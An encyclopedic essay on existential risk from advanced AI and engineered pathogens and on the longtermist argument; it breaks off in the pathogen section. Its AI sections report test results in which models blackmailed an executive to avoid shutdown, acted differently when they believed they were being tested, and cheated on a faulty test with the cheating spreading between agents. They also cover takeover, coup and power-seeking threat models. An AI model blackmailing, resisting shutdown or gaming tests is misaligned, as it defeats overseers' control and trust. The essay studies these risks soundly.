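# Existential risk from advanced AI and engineered pathogens, and the longtermist case for acting on it

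## The argument from existential risk and its basic terms

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another irreversible outcome that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Many philosophers and scientists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens both carry such a risk. Some of them conclude that people alive now have an unusually heavy responsibility for whether humanity has a future. Their argument uses computer science and biology to assess the threats, and moral philosophy to assess how much would be lost.

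The philosophical part of the argument goes back largely to the closing pages of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is larger. He supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

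His reason was how long human history might still last. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second (about four-tenths, if civilisation is five thousand years old). Humanity could still have the rest of that history after a war that left survivors, but not after one that killed everyone.

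Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would count all the happiness that never came about. Others see little value in that sum and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and moral progress. They would agree because they expect the highest achievements of these kinds to come in future centuries.

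Parfit's argument depends on the survivors recovering. A war that killed 99 per cent of today's population would leave about 80 million people. If they and their descendants never rebuilt a civilisation, most of what Parfit valued would be lost, just as it would be if the war killed everyone. Later writers therefore centre their definitions of existential risk on permanence rather than the number of deaths.

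### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" to this debate in a 2002 paper, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the vocabulary by the research group Convergence Analysis. He used it for any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". About ten years later he revised the wording, which now required the extinction to be premature and the lost potential to be for desirable development.

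Both qualifications matter. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Only an early end is therefore a catastrophe in a sense that bears on decisions. A civilisation could also last for a very long time and keep growing more powerful under conditions that nobody would call desirable.

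Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but he specifies that most of that potential must be lost. An event that destroyed a tenth of it would not qualify, however terrible it was.

Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds by the outcome that becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world permanently without humans. An unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but without civilisation. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. For instance, an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take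 permanent control of the world, or humans might lose control to AI systems and never regain it. When values, institutions or power become fixed in this way for a very long time, it is called lock-in.

Replacement is a harder case. Greaves argues that if beings with at least our intelligence and capacity for wellbeing replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, whether those beings evolved from us or we built them. An existential catastrophe can also happen without any visible harm at the time. Ord compares a civilisation that irrevocably gives up further technological progress to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. No one suffers at the time, but most of the potential is lost.

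A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills or harms a large share of humanity but allows recovery. Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages" from existential catastrophe for this reason. The two may be very hard to tell apart during an event. If a totalitarian government seized the whole world and seemed certain to last, nobody living under it could know that it would never fall. Greaves therefore inclines towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value (a term explained below), so that people can apply the term using the evidence they have at the time.

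Existential risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe will occur, and careless use of the terms has made at least one estimate unclear. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, modelling pandemics that might arise from a certain kind of research, assumed that each had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". According to Convergence Analysis, later reviewers complained that this wording leaves it unclear whether one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction or would only carry some risk of it.

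Some people deny that extinction would be very bad. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so it is unclear how the absence of people who never exist could be a great loss. Others think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or that humans harm other species so much that an early end would be a net gain. Greaves observes that even these people may find the wider concept of existential risk useful, since they would probably regard permanent totalitarian rule as a disaster.

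### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is among the main moral priorities of our time. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, distinguish it from familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which usually concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away.

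Strong longtermism goes further, and Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it in *The case for strong longtermism* as the view that what matters most about our actions today is how they affect the far future, which they count as starting about a century from now. They restrict the claim to the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends unrestricted money or which career someone chooses. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefits come then. They compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters far more for the rest of their life than for how enjoyable the next few years are. Their claim is comparative, and they do not think that the good people can do in the near term is small.

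A person can hold one of these concerns without the other. The PhilPapers bibliography distinguishes longtermism from the claim that preventing human extinction is especially valuable. A longtermist might care most about improving institutions that will last, while someone with no interest in the distant future might still want to prevent extinction because it would kill eight billion people.

Expected value is the usual way to compare options whose results are uncertain. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose one rescue programme is certain to save 10 lives, while another at the same cost has a 1 per cent chance of saving 5,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of the second programme is 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 lives, five times that of the first, even though the second will almost certainly fail. Most people accept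 this reasoning when the odds are moderate, but many become uneasy as the probability of success shrinks and the number of lives at stake grows.

### Advanced AI and engineered pathogens

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and computer code to answering scientific questions. Advanced AI means the most capable of these systems and their likely successors, including ones that might match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Developers train such a system on large amounts of data and then refine it, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and the result can differ from what they wanted. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.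 A system that departs from those intentions is misaligned.

Synthetic biology applies engineering principles to the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, including making DNA to order. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Positioning Synthetic Biology to Meet the Challenges of the 21st Century* (2013) describes the field's definition as still fluid. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) lists drought-resistant crops, renewable energy sources and advanced medicines among the benefits. The main worry is that someone could use the same abilities to recreate a dangerous organism or make a new one. An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism or virus that people have deliberately altered or designed.

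That worry is older than modern AI, as the National Academies note, but the two technologies now overlap. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new AI models in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In the same review, they classify loss of control over AI separately, as a kind of malfunction. AI can therefore enter the argument both as a danger in itself and as an aid to people who want to cause a different danger.

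### The standard argument

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out what they call the standard argument for longtermism, by which they mean strong longtermism. This five-step argument concerns existential risks from present or future advanced technology.

1. These risks are worryingly high. AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons are the main areas of concern, and for the first time in history people are creating technologies that could destroy humanity's entire future.
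2. Society could reduce them significantly. Greaves and Tarsney mention efforts to avoid war between great powers, technical safety tools for AI, preparation for pandemics and legal regulation of dangerous technologies. Philanthropists could pay for such work, talented people could make careers of it, and policymakers could fund it or pass the rules.
3. The stakes are enormous, because an existential catastrophe would cost humanity a future that could otherwise run for millions or billions of years. Even a tiny reduction in the risk therefore has very high expected value.
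4. Most of what is at stake lies in the far future, more than a hundred or even a thousand years away.
5. The expected far-future benefit of reducing the risks is therefore vastly greater than any benefit that people could plausibly expect to deliver within the next hundred years.

Greaves and Tarsney allow that some other kind of action might do even more good than reducing these risks. But they reason that it would have to do so through its effects on the far future, which is enough for the longtermist conclusion.

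A rough calculation shows how lopsided the last step is. Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets in malarial regions as a near-term benchmark. The nets save a life for around $4,000, so a billion dollars spent on them would save about 250,000 people. If the same amount spent on safety research lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million, it would save ten billion lives in expectation, based on what Greaves and Tarsney call a typical lower-end estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> expected future lives. That is 40,000 times as many as the nets would save. If the estimate of future lives were a thousand times smaller, the research would still save 40 times as many.

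Disputing the exact size of the future therefore does little to weaken the argument. Critics would do better to deny that spending the billion dollars would predictably reduce the risk at all, or that reducing it would secure a long future if other dangers soon followed. They could also refuse to count people who may never exist, or to let tiny probabilities of vast benefits decide what anyone does.

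Greaves and Tarsney's conclusion is also limited to the value of actions, given the evidence available when people choose. They leave open what anyone is obliged to do, and they assume the premises to see what follows, without claiming to be certain of them. They think the argument most directly supports a considerable but possibly quite modest shift of resources towards a few technological risks.

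### Where the argument came from

Parfit made the comparison in 1984 but proposed no programme of action. In 2003 Bostrom argued from total utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, that people should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Greaves and MacAskill name that paper as a precedent for their own, along with 2013 work by Nick Beckstead, who argued from somewhat broader assumptions that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2013, and Greaves cites him for the idea that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could have very high expected value.

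Parfit supervised Ord's doctorate, and Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* traces the origins of *The Precipice* to that period. Ord had worked on global poverty and writes that he turned to the long-term future "only reluctantly", after deciding that existential risks were as urgent as present suffering and even more neglected. By the time Greaves and colleagues published their 608-page volume in 2025, the debate had drawn in economists, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists. The volume's contributors included both critics and supporters of longtermism.

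The five steps call for different kinds of evidence. The next three sections cover whether the risks are high, which depends on how AI and engineered pathogens could do such damage and on the basis for the published probabilities. The size and timing of the stakes depend on who counts among the people who would lose, and then on how much danger would remain after the present one had passed. Another section covers whether the coming decades offer unusual influence over all this. The claim that society can reduce the risks is discussed alongside the problem of acting on small probabilities and uncertain effects, and the step from value to duty comes after that.

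## How advanced AI could end or permanently limit humanity's future

The standard argument begins with the claim that the risks are worryingly high. For AI, that claim requires an explanation of how a program's abilities could lead to human extinction or to a future that people can no longer control, because intelligence alone does no harm.

Writers on the subject have proposed three main routes. AI systems could take power that nobody meant to give them. A small group of people could use obedient AI systems to seize control and keep it. Or people could lose their influence bit by bit, as AI replaces them in the economy and the state, without anyone seizing anything. (AI's possible help to makers of pathogens belongs with the biological threats in the next section.)

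### Misaligned systems that seek power

The most widely discussed version of the takeover argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He starts from the fact that humans control their surroundings far more than any other species does, apparently because they plan, learn and cooperate so well. He thinks that building agents much better at these things than people are is "playing with fire".

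Some writers compare humanity's position with advanced AI to that of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they have never controlled whether mice survive. Humans will also control much of the process that produces advanced AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

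Carlsmith's own argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. He asks how likely it is that all of the following will hold by 2070, assuming for each premise that the earlier ones are true.

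1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
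5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The third premise is about two engineering problems, and a developer can have a product that sells without solving the harder one. Carlsmith expects developers to vary widely in caution. Some may overestimate how well they can predict how a system will behave. Others may know that a system could be unsafe and release it anyway because a competitor is about to release theirs.

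Greaves's point about replacement can be raised against the sixth premise, since the AI systems that took over might go on to create something good. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone leads to good values. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right for humanity, but only if people knowingly choose to.

### Instrumental convergence

The fourth premise relies on instrumental convergence, an idea that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed in papers published in 2008 and 2012 respectively. Some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so an intelligent agent is likely to pursue them whatever its final goal. The clearest example is staying in existence, because a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone has switched the robot off. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged,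 thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources, and all the goals on it are forms of power or ways of getting it.

Carlsmith illustrates the danger of power-seeking AI with a system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but it poses no threat to humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to help it plan the supply, or resisted when its operators tried to take back the grid. Unlike radioactive contamination, which is also hard to contain, a capable agent seeking power would actively work against the people trying to stop it.

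A simple form of power-seeking has already appeared in a game. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for hiding and finding, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they did not need, to keep the seekers from using them. Carlsmith notes that the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour, and may well have designed the game to see whether it would emerge.

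Sceptics point out that most people are intelligent and few of them try to rule the world. Carlsmith answers that gaining power usually takes a lot of effort. Most people sensibly don't spend their lives trying to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system with unusual abilities might be able to gain a great deal of power as easily as a person could pick up that cheque.

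Other sceptics say that humans want power because evolution favoured those who sought it, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith replies that the argument depends only on planning and the usefulness of power, not on an inherited drive. But he accepts that training might remove the tendency to seek power fairly easily, since developers, unlike evolution, would be trying to remove it. He lists this whole part of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

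### How the premises multiply

Because each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, multiplying them gives the probability that all six hold.

| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
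| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent, even though Carlsmith considers four of the six premises more likely than not. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Using low and high values for the premises, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central figure moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

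Readers who disagree with Carlsmith's probabilities can substitute their own. Someone who is certain that people will build such systems can set the first two premises to 100 per cent, and the other numbers then give about 10 per cent. Doubling the probability of alignment difficulty as well gives about 20 per cent.

Breaking an argument into steps can make its conclusion seem too unlikely, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, and each added step tends to lower the total. They may also fail to fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Carlsmith also worries about overestimating the risk, because most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern and because stories this specific about the future usually turn out wrong.

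### The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are much more confident. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at practically every mental task. They argue that if any group builds one "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare).

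According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The book's central reason is that training does not let developers choose the goals a system ends up with, and very few of the possible goals would leave room for people. They argue that a superintelligence would use the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes, and humans would be unable to stop it.

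They also think someone may well build it. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction written separately from the book, points out that the leading AI companies openly aim for AI general enough to do anything a human can. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI could speed up AI research, and that no law of physics prevents machine minds from matching biological ones.

In Carlsmith's terms, they treat alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment as close to certain once a superintelligence exists. The claim applies only to current techniques and understanding, so it would not cover a superintelligence built with a much better science of AI.

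*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence but isn't. Barnett and his colleagues are not neutral, since critics accuse their own work of endangering the world, as they acknowledge at the outset. Still, they identify a real gap in the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that we don't know what a superintelligence would want, yet they are nearly certain about what it would do. Their conclusion therefore requires instrumental convergence to be a very reliable guide to behaviour.

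### Would agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that instrumental convergence is dependable enough to support even Carlsmith's more modest conclusion. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help agents achieve many different goals, but denies that this shows they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument from instrumental convergence needs this last, much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

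He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system would need to be almost completely indifferent to such things to be willing to ruin humanity in pursuit of its goals.

Thorstad thinks some misalignment is nearly inevitable, but that most of it would be trivial. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Those who argue that misalignment poses an existential risk have to show that training will produce extreme misalignment, and their usual examples come from very simple systems. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys,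 kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks that language models understand people too well for mistakes like these to become catastrophes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model could recognise the right answer to a hypothetical question, while the dispute is about what a system would do when it had something to gain.

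Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, states roughly that in a certain kind of decision problem, most ways of assigning rewards favour actions that keep more options open. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the three options is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a two in three chance that it prefers to stay on. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

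Thorstad objects to this kind of counting with an imaginary network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave and can only do the equivalent of counting sheep. If Dreamland contained enough states, the theorem would imply that most agents tend to go there, which would be an easy way to make them safe. If that implication is absurd, the number of available options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

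He also denies that we can work out which goals training will produce by counting the possible goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a road crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, so most ways of reassigning the values that person places on them would favour a crime. But decent people help her because their upbringing and moral understanding made them likely to want to, rather than by luck.

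The best reply is the philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including different probabilities of each result. He considers agents that have randomly generated goals and always choose the option with the highest expected value for them. When one position clearly offers more power than another in this sense, such an agent is more likely to choose it.

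Tarsney also limits this conclusion by proving that many positions have no clear ranking, because different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that likes nearly every outcome wants protection from the few terrible ones, while one that dislikes nearly every outcome wants the ability to bring about the few good ones. In many situations, then, we can't use instrumental convergence to predict anything about an agent with unknown goals.

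It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly any agent that maximises expected value would be tempted to seek such power, unless it expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. Few agents would have such a chance in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

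Tarsney's argument weakens the comparison with robbing a bank, since a bank robber gains a little money and remains subject to everyone else's power. But it does not refute Thorstad's main point. The result concerns agents with unknown goals, and Tarsney acknowledges that real AI systems might predictably have values that make them unlikely to seek power. He adds that the exact odds matter little, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is enough to worry about. But justifying a probability near that high requires knowing what training produces, and tests of existing models provide some evidence on that.

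### Tests of current models

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations that gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had access to emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before attempting it.

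Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid shutdown, and the company knew of no such blackmail attempt in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Good behaviour in an obvious test may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

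Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a less dramatic kind of misbehaviour on a much larger scale. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Across 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave programming problems to 20,111 AI agents running on six frontier models. One of the tests for each program was faulty and rejected correct code, so an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

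When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions and told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. After that, 94 per cent of agents who saw in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

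Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After three rounds, cheating in the networks was at 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them.

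Whether the cheating carried over to new problems depended on the setting. Among agents who started a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if their first record had been empty. The gap almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

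Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports Thorstad's view that training can instil restraint. However, Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

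Misbehaviour has also happened outside simulations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents being tested on their hacking skills went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. It was one of several such incidents across the sector, and the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened security. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the same institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

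These results give some support to the premise that alignment is difficult. They show that models can break rules they have read and could easily state, and that a model with a good record working alone may behave badly in a group. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations likely to cause it.

They offer even less support for the later premises. An agent that cheats on a faulty test is trying to finish its task, and no agent in Vaid's experiments tried to gain lasting power. Blackmail to avoid shutdown comes closer to what Bostrom and Omohundro predicted, but it happened in a fictional scenario that left the model few other options. Tarsney's argument is strongest for a system that could gain near-absolute power, and nobody can safely test what a system would do with that chance.

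### A small group that uses AI to seize lasting control

Carlsmith's estimate excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. This could happen even if the AI systems did exactly what their users wanted, and success at alignment would then make the danger worse.

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and many coups have failed because too few people went along. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse.

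Advanced AI might let one person or a small group seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that governments and armies later come to depend on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons development or hacking.

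Even a worldwide coup would be an existential catastrophe only if its results were permanent. Past dictators died, quarrelled with their allies or lost wars. The argument so far shows only that AI could weaken a check that every earlier ruler faced. Whether AI could make a regime last for a very long time is a separate question, which is discussed again with the claim that this century is unusually influential.

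The main counterargument is that no group will get far enough ahead. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. That seems plausible while companies compete closely and many of them publish their models. It would be less plausible if a single company or government controlled the most capable systems, or if AI research sped up so much that a lead of a few months became decisive.

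Policies that limit control of powerful AI to a few people make it easier to guard against misaligned systems and criminal misuse, but they also make it easier for those people to seize power.

### A gradual loss of human influence

The remaining route, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), involves no plot by humans or machines. The paper starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These needs give ordinary people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak.

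Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. Companies that keep their human staff would lose business to those that replace them, and governments that insist on human decisions would fall behind their rivals. Each replacement would make sense to the company or government making it. But wages would then matter less to the economy, tax revenue would depend less on citizens' work, and an army of machines would not need volunteers. Some oil-rich states offer a partial precedent, because rulers who live on oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens.

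The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies run largely by AI would lobby for rules that suit them, and governments that rely on those companies for revenue would have reason to agree. People might still vote and own property, but with little effect. If their influence fell far enough, they might be unable to win it back, and the outcome could be as permanent as a takeover. In an extreme case, the economy might stop providing what people need to survive.

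In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread even though no agent set out to spread it, which is a small example of how a group can drift without any plan.

A gradual process leaves time to respond, however. People would keep control of legislatures, courts and company boards for much of it, and could tax AI companies, give citizens a share of the profits or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition between countries would make such measures hard to keep up. That hardly shows that every country would fail, though, and their argument depends on the loss of control being nearly worldwide and irreversible.

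### Institutions as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than technical progress will, which bears on all these routes. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

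Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm, so finding candidate drugs faster does not by itself produce cures at the same rate. They want institutions to reform so that people can benefit sooner, and they criticise those who would preserve existing arrangements for their own sake.

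If they are right, Carlsmith's fifth premise is less likely to be true. A system seeking power would have to deal with banks, armies, courts and electricity companies, none of which changes quickly, so people would have time to notice and respond. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues think alignment should be only one of many defences. They consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected.

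Institutions can slow AI down only while people keep them in place. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, competition would lead people to remove these obstacles themselves, one at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacles that remained. Kapoor and colleagues reject that assumption, and criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for using it as a reason to ignore institutions.

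Part of the disagreement can be tested. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of AI agents doing open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The team plans to repeat the trials regularly with newer models.

Evidence of this kind could change minds, because few of those involved disagree about what is worth protecting. Koçak and colleagues extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from the podcast interviews, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They compared opposing arguments and found that the speakers differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable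 and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

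## How engineered pathogens could threaten human survival

Disease already kills people on a vast scale, so how a pathogen could kill people needs less explaining than how AI could. But no pandemic has come close to killing everyone, and anyone who thinks an engineered one might do so has to explain what would be different.

### Why natural pandemics have not ended humanity

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European civilisation survived. In the sixteenth century, parts of Mexico and Central America lost up to 90 per cent of their people to new diseases, war and conquest, and the survivors' descendants still live there. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, just under 3 per cent of the world's population.

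Ord argues in *The Precipice* that our long survival is evidence that natural risks are low. *Homo sapiens* has lived with natural diseases for about 300,000 years. If they had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out in each century, the odds of lasting this long would be less than one in ten trillion.

That record is a less reliable guide to the present, because people now live closer together, keep animals in huge numbers and can carry an infection across the world in a day. They also have vaccines, hospitals and a germ theory of disease. Ord finds it hard to say whether these changes have raised or lowered the danger overall. His critics think they have fairly clearly lowered it, since the death rate from infectious disease in the United States fell by about 90 per cent over the twentieth century.

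Natural diseases have not driven humans extinct partly because evolution favours the variants of a pathogen that leave the most descendants, not those that do the most harm. A pathogen usually needs living hosts to reproduce, so killing them quickly can limit its spread. Evolution has no tendency to push towards the death of every host, but it doesn't reliably make diseases mild either, since a pathogen can spread successfully while killing many of the people it infects.

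Disease has helped drive other species extinct. In *Evidence for the Role of Infectious Disease in Species Extinction and Endangerment*, Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006) found that it had contributed to less than 4 per cent of the plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500. Biologists have since blamed a fungal disease of amphibians for declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which they presume extinct. But many of those species lived in small areas, whereas humans live on every continent and can understand what is killing them.

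A person designing a pathogen could aim to cause harm, which evolution does not do. This is the main reason to treat engineered pathogens separately from natural ones, and it makes the record of natural pandemics much less reassuring. But the designer still has to work within the same biology, which may make the intended outcome impossible.

### What extinction by disease would require

A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of the world's population would be by far the worst event in history but would leave about 800 million people alive. One that killed 99.9 per cent would leave about 8 million, which is probably more than were alive when farming began. A population of 7,000 is near the top of the range of estimates Ord cites for the smallest that could sustain itself. To leave fewer survivors than that, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity, directly or through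 its consequences.

Extinction would therefore require all of the following.

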